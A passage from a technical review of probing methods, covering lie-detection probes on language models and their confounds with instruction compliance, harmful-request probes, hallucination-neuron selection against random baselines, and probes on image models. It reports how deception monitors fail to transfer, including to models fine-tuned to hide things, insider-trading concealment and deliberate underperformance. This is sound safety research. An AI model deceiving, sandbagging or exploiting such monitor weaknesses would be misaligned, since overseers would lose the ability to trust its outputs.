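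### When every candidate has a perfect score

Because AUC depends only on ranking, a probe that already ranks every validation example correctly cannot raise it any further. Suppose a probe's scores follow a bell curve in each class, with the same spread, and the two averages lie d spreads apart. Then

AUC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With d = 5, the AUC is 0.9998. A validation set with 50 examples per class has 2,500 positive–negative pairs, and the probe would get about half a pair wrong on average, so it would usually score exactly 1. A probe with d = 8 would practically always score 1. The validation set often cannot tell these two probes apart, although one separates the classes much more widely.

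AUCs also tie across a penalty grid when the classes are easy to separate, because many weight vectors rank all the examples correctly, from a nearly unpenalised fit to something close to the difference between the class means. Breaking the tie toward the stronger penalty can therefore select a quite different direction from breaking it toward the weaker one. Choosing the earliest of several tied layers favours the first layer where any usable trace of the label appears. For instruction pairs, that could be the layer where attention has just carried a trace of the word "honest" or "dishonest" into the statement.

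This would explain why the rule selected layers 4 and 5, but von Klinski and colleagues do not show that it happened. They report the selected layers but not the validation AUCs, so each early layer could also have had the highest AUC on its own, without a tie.

A tie did occur in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, which trains on the same kind of instruction pairs and also takes the earliest layer with the highest AUC. In Llama-3.1-8B, the cross-validated AUC was at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20 and exactly 1.000 at layers 12 and 13, so the rule chose layer 12. A logistic probe there scored 1.000 on held-out instruction pairs and 0.974 on AI Liar, a small test set in which the honest and deceptive answers again have identical wording. It scored 0.706 on Roleplaying, where the answers differ. The study fitted its detection probes only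 at the chosen layer, so we cannot tell from its results whether layer 13 or layer 20 would have transferred better.

Log loss would break many of these ties, because it can differ between probes that both rank the examples perfectly. But it would select the probe that best separates the instructions, which may be the wrong thing to separate.

### True and false answers under the same prompt

The next table gives AUCs on Llama for all the probes, using the later layers for the two discussed above. It has nine rows for the eight earlier probes because one has both a plain-text and a chat version.

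| What the probe was trained on | Models' own responses | Shared persona prompt | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false facts, plain text | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| True and false facts, chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Instruction pairs, logistic regression | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Instruction pairs, principal direction | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.069 |
| Characters with a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
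| Follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.046 |
| "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.956 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

When both answers follow the persona prompt, the logistic instruction-pair probe's score falls from 0.862 to 0.438 and the follow-up probe's from 0.901 to 0.328. Among the earlier probes that did well on the models' own responses, the two whose scores barely fell were trained on true and false replies to the same prompt, so the labels could not be predicted from the prompt alone.

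The shared prompt also makes the true answer unnatural, because a model playing a conspiracy theorist would not have given it. Von Klinski and colleagues tested whether this mismatch alone explains the losses by placing both answers after the helpful-assistant prompt instead. The false answer is then the unnatural one, but the follow-up probe scored 0.991 and the instruction-pair probe 0.819. The direction of the mismatch evidently matters. Under the persona prompt, the true answer is less likely than the false one and also goes against the prompt.

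On the compliance test, every earlier probe except the self-description probe scored below chance. The self-description probe ranked the models' own responses mostly backwards, so its score of 0.956 is not evidence that it tracks truth. On each of the likelihood and persona-belief tests, only one earlier probe scored below chance.

The compliance result is less consistent on the other models. Two of the nine earlier versions scored above chance on Gemma 3, and five did on Gemma 4. On Gemma 4, the follow-up probe scored at least 0.99 on all three confound tests but only 0.171 with the shared persona prompt, so these three confounds cannot be the whole explanation.

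### Why a penalty sweep cannot find the confound

A small model shows why tuning on the original data would not have helped. Let t be +1 for a true answer and −1 for a false one, and let c be +1 for an answer that follows the instructions and −1 for one that does not. Suppose the activations contain the two coordinates a·t and b·c, and that t and c are equal in every training and validation example. A ridge probe for truth then has the weights

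w_t = a / (a² + b² + λ/n) and w_c = b / (a² + b² + λ/n)

On the validation data, the score of a true answer is (a² + b²) / (a² + b² + λ/n), which is positive for every λ, and false answers get the same value with a minus sign. The AUC is 1 across the whole grid. In a compliance test, where c = −t, a true answer scores

(a² − b²) / (a² + b² + λ/n)

With a = 1 and b = 2, this is negative for every λ above zero, so the AUC is 0 across the whole grid. Standardising the coordinates would make a and b equal, so all answers would score zero and the AUC would be 0.5. Scaling can therefore change how the probe behaves in the new test while the validation score stays at 1.

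Because real activations are noisy, changing the penalty can shift the balance between the two coordinates. The sweep would still select whichever mixture best predicts a label that means both "true" and "compliant". Separating these two meanings requires validation examples in which only one of them applies.

### Training data designed around the confounds

Von Klinski and colleagues included such examples in their new probe's training set. They started with the true and false statements in chat format and added questions with an instruction to answer falsely. In one example, the instruction "No matter the question, always answer with No" comes before a question about whether oxygen has the symbol O. They supplied both answers and labelled "Yes" as honest. On these questions, the models put more than 99% of the probability on the false answer they were instructed to give.

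The perfect scores on the likelihood and compliance tests are therefore weak evidence of general robustness, and the authors call them unsurprising. The persona data are a fairer test because the training set contains no personas. Adding the new questions to the chat-format facts in training raised the AUC on the persona data, under the shared prompt, from 0.885 to about 0.975. Both probes are logistic regressions on layer 20, at the token that ends the assistant's turn, so the gain came from the added training data.

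Averages hide some weak results. On Gemma 3, the new probe scored 0.900 under the shared prompt but only 0.693 for the persona of a British wizard from the Harry Potter books. A probe trained on replies to the same prompt had a higher average there, at 0.934.

### What other validation data can do

The 2025 Apollo study and the October 2026 study of safety-relevant behaviours both fixed λ at 10 on standardised activations, but they used different data to choose a layer. In the Apollo study, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used layer 22 of Llama 3.3 70B and reached 0.964 on Roleplaying. The later study chose layer 12 of an 8-billion-parameter model by cross-validation on instruction pairs and reached 0.706. It suggests that model size explains the gap. But if the Apollo layer was chosen for its performance on role-play, as von Klinski and colleagues indicate, that choice could also have raised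 the Apollo score on a role-play test.

Natarajan and colleagues tuned the penalty on Gemma 2 9B and found λ = 1 best. They also trained 2,000 probes, varying the instructions, facts, tokens and layers. The wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in AUC. The layer explained only 2.7%, but it might have explained more if they had tried layers other than 20, 25 and 31.

They then used 50 examples from each of three test datasets to choose one probe for all ten datasets, and excluded those examples from testing. This raised the average AUC from 0.689 to 0.721. Choosing the best instructions for each dataset after seeing its test scores gave 0.797, though selection bias inflates this figure somewhat. Part of the advantage is real, because the best of 16 probes on one half of a dataset was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance.

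When a probe transfers badly, the information it needed may still have been present in its training activations. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained probes on Roleplaying with λ = 10 and tested them on three other deception datasets, where AUCs ranged from 0.606 to 0.874. Probes trained on the target datasets reached 0.869 to 0.950 using only the 100 leading principal directions of the Roleplaying activations.

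Yoo and Skapars next picked 8 to 15 of those directions using target labels, but still fitted the weights on Roleplaying. This raised the AUC from 0.706 to 0.929 on a dataset about concealed insider trading. They call the result an upper bound, because a researcher would have no target labels for an unknown kind of lie. Keeping the directions with the largest weights in the Roleplaying probe brought no improvement. A language model also chose a set of directions from their descriptions, without target data. That set reached 0.881 on insider trading but only 0.662 on deliberate underperformance, compared with 0.832 for the set chosen using target labels.

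A more varied validation set does not remove the problem either. Cooney and colleagues chose the layer, classifier and penalty on 3,000 examples with many kinds of prompted lies, and kept the prompts and questions separate from the test set. They then tested the probes on 13 models that they had fine-tuned to hide something. For the Apollo design, median balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on lies and on honest answers) fell from 0.85 to 0.52. AUC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so the probe still ranked many answers correctly, but its threshold classified them barely better than chance.

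A lie detector's results can be sensitive to how its threshold is set, even on familiar data. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their detector caught 96% of lies on the Roleplaying dataset at a false-positive rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues found that the released code set the threshold from single-token scores, although the method classifies whole responses by their average score. When the threshold was set from response averages, the detector caught 73.2% of the lies.

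### Harmful requests and the words of the prompt

Probes that flag harmful requests have a similar weakness, which a text-only baseline can reveal in this case. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found that such probes were at least 98% accurate on prompts like those in training, but simple classifiers based on word counts mostly exceeded 95%. When they turned harmful requests into harmless ones with the same structure, such as "How to make a bread" instead of "How to make a bomb", the probes still flagged most of the harmless versions.

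Their results also show that a near-tie in accuracy can be a poor guide to transfer. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes on the middle and last layers were 99.6% and 99.5% accurate on familiar prompts, but caught 31.7% and 41.7% of an unfamiliar set of harmful prompts. That set has no harmless prompts, so a shifted threshold could account for some of the misses.

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, used harder training data. The dataset, XSTest, pairs questions such as "How can I kill a Python process?" with "How can I kill a person?", so alarming words occur in both classes. Tsatsos fixed C at 1, standardised on the training prompts, and chose each layer by its score on types of prompt left out of the fit. Across four base models, the probes' AUCs on new types of prompt ranged from 0.878 to 0.931, well short of saturation. The best text-only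 classifier, which counted short sequences of characters, scored 0.728.

On prompts from OR-Bench, another benchmark, the probes scored 0.669 to 0.840 and the text classifier scored 0.640. For Llama-3.1-8B, the lowest-scoring model, the intervals for the probe and the text classifier overlapped. The probes evidently use more than character counts, but how much more depends on the test set.

At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are benign, compared with at most 3% of ordinary instructions. A threshold chosen on XSTest, where it caught 90% of the unsafe prompts, caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench.

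## Hallucination neurons and the random-subset baseline

Researchers also use probes to locate a property in a network. They choose a small set of neurons, autoencoder features or attention heads, fit a probe to that set alone, and take a good score as evidence that the property is there. A neuron here is one unit in the feed-forward part of a transformer layer, and an attention head is a unit that moves information between tokens.

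*H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes such a claim about hallucinations, which are fluent but false answers. The researchers asked six language models each trivia question ten times and, for each model, kept 1,000 questions it always got right and 1,000 it always got wrong. They measured how much each neuron contributed to its layer's output while the model wrote the answer. They then fitted a logistic probe with a penalty on the weights' absolute values, which sets most weights to zero, and called the neurons with positive weights H-Neurons. These make up less than 0.1% of each model's neurons, or about 35 of 348,160 in Gemma-3-4B.

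Probes on the H-Neurons were 70% to 84% accurate on new answers to TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, while probes on the same number of random neurons were 56% to 68% accurate. Across six models and four datasets, probes on the H-Neurons were more accurate than probes on random neurons in 23 of 24 comparisons.

### What a random set controls for

A probe may predict well from 35 neurons because those neurons are unusually informative, or because almost any 35 would do. Only a comparison with other sets of neurons can distinguish these explanations. The sets must be the same size, since a probe usually improves with more inputs. Control tasks and untrained networks do not provide this comparison, because neither changes which neurons the probe uses.

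The random sets should also come from the same layers as the selected neurons. Early layers often hold little information about the coming answer. If a method selects neurons mostly from late layers and the random sets cover all layers, the selected set can outperform them just because it comes from more informative layers. Researchers therefore count the selected neurons in each layer and draw the same number at random from that layer. If 10 of 16 selected neurons are in layer 25 and 6 are in layer 30, every random set has 10 from layer 25 and 6 from layer 30. Any remaining advantage must come from the choice of neurons within each layer.

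### NeuroActiSep

Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi (2026), in *NeuroActiSep*, made this comparison for many set sizes. They tested 7- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Mistral, Qwen and Llama at the last token of the prompt, before the model starts to answer. Each neuron gets the score

score = |mean δ before hallucinations − mean δ before true answers| × ‖w_out‖

where δ is the neuron's output minus the gate signal that controls it, and ‖w_out‖ is the length of the vector through which the neuron acts on the rest of the network. A neuron scores highly if δ differs between the two kinds of answer and the neuron has a strong connection to later layers.

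They ranked the neurons on 8,000 examples from CounterFact, a dataset of simple facts. First they tested large sets, with as many neurons as the model's main activation vector has coordinates (3,584 for Qwen and 4,096 for the others). These are the AUCs of linear probes in cross-validation on CounterFact:

| Input to the probe | Mistral | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked neurons | 0.825 | 0.738 | 0.753 |
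| Random neurons from all layers, mean of 50 draws | 0.829 | 0.753 | 0.768 |
| Lowest-ranked neurons | 0.507 | 0.515 | 0.520 |
| Low-ranked neurons that vary a lot | 0.600 | 0.577 | 0.568 |
| Final layer's activation vector | 0.797 | 0.727 | 0.736 |

Randomly drawn neurons scored slightly higher than the selected neurons in all three models. Without the random draws, the selection would have looked successful, because the selected neurons beat the final layer and both sets of low-ranked neurons.

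Derogar Odolou and colleagues then tested smaller sets of neurons on two other datasets, TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, the latter of which has 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. They kept the ranking from CounterFact and used the new labels only to fit the probes, so chance patterns in the test data could not influence which neurons were chosen. For each of seven budgets, doubling from 4 to 256 neurons, they drew 250 random sets matched by layer.

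On TriviaQA, the selected neurons beat the random average for every model and budget, with the largest advantage at the smallest budgets. On TruthfulQA, they beat it for Mistral at budgets up to 64 neurons and narrowly for Llama at budgets up to 128, but never for Qwen.

Beating the average of the random sets is weak evidence on its own, because a randomly drawn set would do so about half the time. The TriviaQA result is convincing mainly because it holds in all 21 comparisons, though these are not independent because each larger set contains the smaller ones. With 250 draws, the study could also have reported how many random sets did at least as well as the selected one.

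With the large sets, linear probes on the selected neurons had these AUCs on the two datasets:

| Dataset | Mistral | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.802 | 0.742 | 0.768 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.737 | 0.671 | 0.744 |

On TruthfulQA, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.014 to 0.033 across folds, so small differences are hard to interpret. On TriviaQA, 16 selected neurons beat a linear probe on the final layer, which scored 0.762, 0.720 and 0.749. The ranking is therefore useful for building a very small detector, even though many other neurons carry related information.

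### Why random sets do well

Suppose every neuron is a noisy copy of the same internal signal. In this invented example, the signal differs between true and false answers by 1.2 times its own standard deviation, which limits the AUC to 0.80. Each neuron adds independent noise with variance τ², in units of the signal's variance. A probe that averages k neurons reduces the noise variance to τ²/k, and the AUC formula used for the lie detectors gives

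AUC = Φ(d / √2), where d = 1.2 / √(1 + τ²/k)

Selected neurons are cleaner copies, with τ² = 4, while random ones have τ² = 100.

| Neurons | Selected | Random | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.16 |
| 16 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| 64 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| 256 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.04 |
| 1,024 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.01 |

Individual random neurons are poor predictors, but averaging enough of them removes most of the noise. Random sets can even outperform selected ones if the selected neurons have correlated noise, because averaging cannot remove the part they share. With a noise correlation of 0.3, 1,024 selected neurons reach only 0.72. This may be why random neurons did better on CounterFact, where the score ranked each neuron separately, without accounting for overlap.

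Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, had found similar redundancy in image models. They fitted linear probes to random subsets of neurons from the last layer before the output. In ResNet50, a probe on 20% of the neurons came within 5% of the full layer's accuracy on the ten-class CIFAR10 dataset. Five random draws at each subset size gave very similar results.

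The number of neurons a probe can do without depends on the task. A probe on ResNet50 could lose 90% of the layer's neurons on CIFAR10 and still keep 90% of the full layer's accuracy, but it could lose only 20% on a dataset with 102 kinds of flower. When k was large enough, k random neurons did about as well as the layer's k leading principal directions. This makes sense if most of the variation lies along a few directions and each neuron mixes several of them, because a probe can then recover those directions from many different sets of neurons.

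Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, saw the same pattern in hallucinations about medicine. They took all neurons from one layer per model, so the random sets were matched by layer. Selected neurons did better mainly in sets of fewer than about 50, and random sets caught up at around 300 neurons. Probes on 500 random neurons had AUCs of 0.763 to 0.859 across four models, compared with 0.767 to 0.863 for the best probes.

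The H-Neurons result is compatible with these findings because it concerns very small sets of neurons, where selection helps most. It shows that the chosen neurons are unusually informative for their number, but testing a single set size cannot show whether the rest of the network holds the same information.

### Close substitutes for the selected neurons

Even if the selected neurons predict hallucinations far better than random sets do, this does not show that they are the only predictive ones. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the H-Neurons procedure on Gemma 3 4B with three datasets. On the biomedical questions, a probe on eight neurons reached an AUC of 0.974. But of the 22 neurons selected across the datasets, 19 had an absolute correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the procedure left out.

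A penalty on absolute weights tends to keep one neuron from a correlated group and drop the others, and small changes in the data can alter which one it keeps. When Cavus and colleagues refitted the probe to resampled data, two selections shared on average 45% to 69% of the neurons that appeared in either. They also fitted a probe with a penalty on squared weights, which spreads weight across correlated neurons, and its top neurons included at most 25% of the original selection.

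Random sets cannot reveal this problem, because a handful of neurons drawn from 348,160 will rarely include a close substitute for a selected neuron. Cavus and colleagues propose drawing the comparison sets from neurons that correlate strongly with the selected ones, but have not yet run that test.

Intervention experiments also need a random-subset baseline, as in Jiang's deletions. When Cavus and colleagues switched off nine selected neurons, accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 49.6% to 47.2%. Switching off random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, more than half of that drop. Their significance test compared the selected neurons with no intervention, so it does not establish that the selected neurons matter more than random ones. Vankadaru and colleagues compared selected and random neurons directly. Steering the selected neurons changed the output by 0.0042 more than steering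 random ones, with a 95% interval from −0.0002 to 0.0096, which includes zero.

### Ranking quality and probe quality

A good score on the top-ranked neurons may reflect a good probe rather than a good ranking. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, separated these two effects by combining each ranking with different probes. They tested 156 configurations, each with a language, a grammatical attribute such as tense, and a layer of multilingual BERT.

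They compared three ways of ranking neurons: by the weights of a linear probe, by a probe that assumes each neuron's values follow a bell curve, and by the difference between class averages, which needs no probe. They used both probes to test each ranking from the top and from the bottom, along with a random order.

In almost half of the configurations, the top-ranked neurons did best, followed by random neurons and then the bottom-ranked ones. In the others, one probe could do better with random or bottom-ranked neurons than the other did with its own top-ranked neurons. Sometimes the Gaussian probe was the better one, often on parts of speech, where it could memorise words. In other configurations, the neurons' values did not follow a Gaussian distribution, and the linear probe did better even with a poor ranking.

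To judge a ranking, researchers therefore need to keep the probe fixed and change only the neurons. When Antverg and Belinkov did this for small sets of neurons, the linear probe was more accurate with neurons from the bell-curve method's ranking than with those from its own. The comparison in *NeuroActiSep* also meets this requirement, because it uses the same kind of probe for selected and random neurons.

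In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) address the problem by searching directly for the best set of neurons. For small sets, their algorithm can prove that no other set of the same size fits the training data better. They first narrow the search to the neurons whose average activation differs most between classes, so the proof covers only sets drawn from those neurons.

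As with the birth-year probes, the best choice for prediction may not be the best for changing the output. Antverg and Belinkov's ranking by class averages usually did worse than the other two rankings in probing, but it was often the best for choosing neurons to edit. In one layer, editing 50 of the neurons it ranked highest changed a Spanish word's gender but kept the same word in 37% of predictions, compared with 29% for 50 neurons from the linear probe's ranking.

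### Reporting the comparison

*Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rai and Ganguly, 2026), a particle physics study, gives enough detail to work out a p-value. Rai and Ganguly trained a small transformer to recognise jets (sprays of particles) that come from top quarks. It has four attention heads in each of four layers. They chose six of the 16 heads, switched off the other ten and measured how well the remaining network classified jets. The AUCs therefore measure the network itself rather than a probe, but the comparison with random sets works the same way.

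The chosen heads scored 0.953, compared with 0.979 for the full network. Across 200 random sets of six heads, the mean was 0.869 and the standard deviation 0.125, and 8 sets scored at least 0.953. If the chosen set were just another random draw, it would be equally likely to take any of the 201 places in the combined ranking. The probability of at least ninth place is

p = (8 + 1) / (200 + 1) = 0.045

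The added ones count the chosen set itself, and they prevent p from being zero when no random set does as well.

Rai and Ganguly report that the chosen set is at the 96th percentile. They sensibly avoid estimating a p-value from the mean and standard deviation. The chosen set is only 0.67 standard deviations above the mean, which would correspond to a p-value of about 0.25 if the distribution were normal. That figure would be misleading because the distribution is not normal, since some sets fall below 0.65 while none can exceed 1.

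The p-value also does not show that the six heads are unique. There are 8,008 possible sets of six heads from 16, and if 4% of them perform as well, that is about 320 sets. Because the 4% is estimated from only 200 draws, the 95% interval for that count is roughly 140 to 620.

The random sets were not matched by layer. The chosen set has two heads in the first layer, three in the second, none in the third and one in the fourth. Only 6 × 4 × 1 × 4 = 96 sets have this pattern, so researchers could test them all and rank the chosen set exactly. Matching might matter because one first-layer head alone achieves 88.6% of the full network's AUC. A random set of six includes this head 37.5% of the time, while a layer-matched set includes it half the time.

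The winner's curse also makes the p-value too low if researchers choose the heads using the same data they use for the comparison. Rai and Ganguly did this, ranking the heads by how much switching off each one lowered the network's confidence on test jets. If the scores of all sets differ only by chance, a researcher who tries 20 sets and keeps the one with the highest test score will get a p-value of 0.05 or less about 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰), instead of 5%.

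With 50,000 test jets, AUCs vary little by chance, so this bias is probably small here. It could be much larger on a dataset as small as TruthfulQA. A separate test set removes it, as it does with layers.

Each of these comparisons needs more than one random set. In *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023) studied models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They kept only a few random directions of the final activations and passed these reduced activations to the model's own classifier. With as few as three directions, accuracy sometimes matched the full model's and sometimes fell far below it. One lucky draw could therefore make an important set of directions look irrelevant.

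The number of random sets drawn also limits how small the p-value can be. The minimum is 1/2 with one set and 1/6 with five. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 sets, and the 250 in *NeuroActiSep* would allow a p-value as low as 0.004.

### A separate penalty sweep for the random sets

A random set also needs its own penalty sweep, because the best penalty for the selected neurons may not suit it. Derogar Odolou and colleagues fixed C at 1 for all linear probes and did not rescale the inputs. Their selection score favours neurons with large effects, so random neurons probably have smaller values and are penalised more at the same C.

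For a logistic probe with balanced classes and a weak signal, the share of the unpenalised weight that an uncorrelated neuron keeps is about

(variance / 4) / (variance / 4 + 1/(Cn))

The table gives this share for three invented neurons, using C = 1 and roughly the number of training examples available for Mistral.

| Neuron's standard deviation | TriviaQA, n = 9,600 | TruthfulQA, n = 630 |
|---|---|---|
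| 1 | 100% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 96% | 61% |
| 0.01 | 19% | 2% |

The extra shrinkage could hurt the random sets by suppressing useful neurons, but it could also help them on TruthfulQA, where a probe on 256 neurons can easily overfit 630 examples. Only a sweep over penalty strengths would show which effect is larger. For a fair comparison, researchers should choose the penalty for each random set on validation data, using the same grid and selection rule as for the selected set.

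If the penalty also determines how many inputs a probe keeps, matching the sets in size requires a different penalty for each. *SAE-Audit* (2026), which predicts properties of clinical trials from a language model's activations, relaxes the penalty for random directions until the probe keeps at least as many inputs as the autoencoder probe. In one task, the autoencoder probe kept 107 features and the other probe kept 408 random directions. For the main comparison, *SAE-Audit* selected the 107 random directions with the largest weights and refitted the probe to them. The sets were then equal in size, but the penalty for each probe was not necessarily the best one for prediction.

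Comparisons with the full layer also need a separate penalty sweep. In Vankadaru and colleagues' study, probes on 500 random neurons scored higher than probes on the full layer in every model, for example 0.807 against 0.769 in BioMistral. The full layer includes those 500 neurons, so it holds at least as much information. But its probe has 11,008 or 14,336 weights to fit with about 17,000 training examples, and a stronger penalty might remove much of the difference.

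## Image models and the probe that succeeds on random features

A probe can succeed on a random set of neurons because a trained network spreads related information over many of its neurons. A probe can also succeed when every weight in the network is random. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) argue in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that a linear probe can recover almost any smooth property from a random network if the network is wide enough. They propose three further tests to distinguish such a network from one whose activations vary mainly with the property.

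### Why random features are enough

A random feature is a function of the input whose settings are drawn at random and then held fixed, such as a cosine wave with a random direction and frequency. We write φ_ω(x) for the feature with settings ω.

1. Suppose the property f equals an average over all possible features, each multiplied by its own weight β(ω).
2. A random network with d units holds a random sample of d features. A probe that gives each unit the weight β(ω)/d computes the average over this sample, which estimates the full average much as a poll estimates public opinion.
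3. If no feature exceeds K in size and the average of β² is at most R², the expected squared error is at most K²R²/d, so it shrinks as the network gets wider.

For k properties, suitable weights with a total squared error below ε exist with probability at least 1 − δ once

d ≥ kK²R² / (εδ)

For one property with variance 1, K = 1 and R = 2, the bound requires 8,000 units to reach an R² of 0.99 (the share of variance the probe explains) with 95% probability. In practice, far fewer units are often enough.

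The result requires bounded, independently drawn features and a property with a finite R. R is small for properties that change smoothly with the input and large for those that change abruptly. The result establishes that good weights exist, but not how many labelled examples a probe needs to find them.

### Three further tests

Kutluozen and colleagues call a network a linear world model of some properties if its activations are a linear function of those properties plus a small remainder. The properties must therefore account for most of the variance in the activations, which is a much stronger condition than being decodable.

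The first test reverses the probe, predicting the activations from the properties. Muzellec and Kar (2025) introduced this in *Reverse Predictivity* to compare image models with the visual cortex of monkeys. With aᵢ as the activations for example i, ā as their mean and fᵢ as the list of property values, the score is

reverse R² = 1 − Σᵢ‖aᵢ − Wfᵢ − m‖² / Σᵢ‖aᵢ − ā‖²

where W and m are the best-fitting weights and constants. If the list contains r independent properties, the score cannot exceed the share of variance in the r leading principal directions. Kutluozen and colleagues also report the score as a fraction of this ceiling.

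The leading-direction test rescales those r directions to equal variance and applies the reverse probe to them. The result is the share of a direction's variance that the properties explain, averaged over the r directions.

The transfer test centres the activations within each visual style, fits an ordinary probe to images in one style, and applies it to images in another.

An invented example shows how the first two tests differ from ordinary probing. Networks A and B each have three uncorrelated activations, and only the first depends on the property. The networks are identical except that B's first activation is three times as large.

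| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Variances of the three activations | 1, 4, 1 | 9, 4, 1 |
| Ordinary probe, R² | 1 | 1 |
| Reverse R² | 0.17 | 0.64 |
| Ceiling | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Fraction of ceiling | 0.25 | 1 |
| Leading-direction score | 0 | 1 |

### The simulation

Kutluozen and colleagues first tried the tests on a problem with known answers. They drew two numbers at random, passed them through 256 fixed random cosine waves, and fed the results to small neural networks. They left some networks with their random weights and trained others to output the two numbers, with or without weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training.

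A probe on the random networks reached an R² near 1 at about 100 units. The table shows the results at 1,024 units. Its last column is for a probe fitted on pairs of numbers near the centre of the range and tested on pairs further out.

| Network | Ordinary probe, R² | Reverse R² | Leading-direction score | R² outside the fitted range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with weight decay | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
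| Trained without weight decay | 1.00 | 0.78 | close to 1 | 1.00 |
| Random | 1.00 | about 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.89 |

The raw reverse score separates the random network most clearly. Dividing by the ceiling would hide much of the difference, because the random network's two leading directions account for only 25% of its variance, so its raw score of about 0.2 would become about 0.8.

Weight decay here penalises the network's weights, which changes its activations. The probe has a separate penalty, which Kutluozen and colleagues fixed at 0.001 throughout the simulation. This penalty affects only how the probe reads existing activations, so strengthening it would not make the two numbers account for more of the variance in a network's activations.

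They suggest that weight decay works by penalising the network's output weights. Reading a number from a low-variance direction takes large output weights, so the network learns to store the number in a high-variance direction. But they applied weight decay to all the weights, so it may simply have removed much of the random variation left from initialisation. At their settings, the optimiser multiplies every weight by 0.998 at each step if the learning rate stays constant. Over 2,000 steps, a weight that training does nothing to maintain shrinks to about 2% of its starting value. Applying weight decay only to the output weights would help to separate the two explanations.

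### Where trained image models fall

The experiments on real image models use SVG-World, a set of drawings built for the study, each showing four people and two animals in varying positions. It has 10,000 scenes in each of two styles, underwater and Western. The 12 properties are the horizontal position and depth of each of the six figures.

They tested six vision transformers and ResNet-50, an older convolutional network. DINOv2 and three sizes of DINOv3 learned from unlabelled images, DeiT from class labels, and CLIP from captioned images. Each cell gives the trained network's score, then the score of an untrained network with the same architecture. The last column gives the correlation between predicted and true positions in the other style.

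| Model | Ordinary probe, R² | Reverse R² | Fraction of ceiling | Leading-direction score | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 small | 0.86 / 0.45 | 0.257 / 0.023 | 0.38 / 0.04 | 0.27 / 0.03 | 0.47 / 0.09 |
| DINOv3 base | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.188 / 0.023 | 0.31 / 0.04 | 0.26 / 0.03 | 0.46 / 0.10 |
| DINOv3 large | 0.91 / 0.74 | 0.169 / 0.024 | 0.26 / 0.05 | 0.24 / 0.02 | 0.48 / 0.06 |
| DINOv2 | 0.91 / 0.58 | 0.224 / 0.028 | 0.35 / 0.05 | 0.26 / 0.04 | 0.34 / 0.07 |
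| DeiT | 0.89 / 0.55 | 0.186 / 0.020 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.23 / 0.02 | 0.26 / 0.02 |
| CLIP | 0.87 / 0.45 | 0.174 / 0.020 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.21 / 0.02 | 0.34 / 0.31 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.93 / 0.95 | 0.325 / 0.220 | 0.55 / 0.49 | 0.40 / 0.35 | 0.27 / 0.46 |

On the reverse and leading-direction tests, the trained transformers score far above their untrained twins but far below the linear world model of the simulation. Their reverse scores are 7 to 11 times their twins', but the 12 positions explain at most about a quarter of the variance in the trained transformers' activations.

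The ordinary scores in the table come from probes with cross-validated penalties. With a fixed penalty of 1, the untrained twin of DINOv3 base scored only 0.33, against 0.88 for the trained network. The twin's activations have 14 to 29 times less variance, so the same penalty shrinks its probe much more. Cross-validating the penalty cut the apparent benefit of training from 0.55 to 0.25. The reverse score changed by at most 0.004, which makes sense because the reverse probe has the same 12 inputs for both networks.

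Raw pixels are a harder baseline to beat. A linear probe on the drawings, reduced to 32 × 32 pixels, predicted the positions with an R² of 0.995, better than a probe on any network in the table. The pixels' reverse score was 0.166, or 0.42 of their ceiling, a larger fraction than any trained transformer in the table reached. So a network does not have to learn anything to do fairly well on the reverse test. The untrained transformers may score badly partly because their random layers scramble structure that is already in the image.

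Kutluozen and colleagues consider transfer between styles the strongest evidence that training matters. In DINOv3 base, with a fixed penalty and activations averaged over the image, the correlation fell from 0.91 within a style to 0.65 across styles. For the untrained twin it fell from 0.51 to 0.23, so the gap between them remained. But CLIP's untrained twin transferred almost as well as CLIP, and ResNet-50's transferred better than the trained network. Transfer of the actual values was also weak. Even after the researchers rescaled the predictions using half of the new style's images, the trained DINOv3 base reached an R² of only 0.16 in one direction and 0.31 in the other.

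### Other images and other encodings

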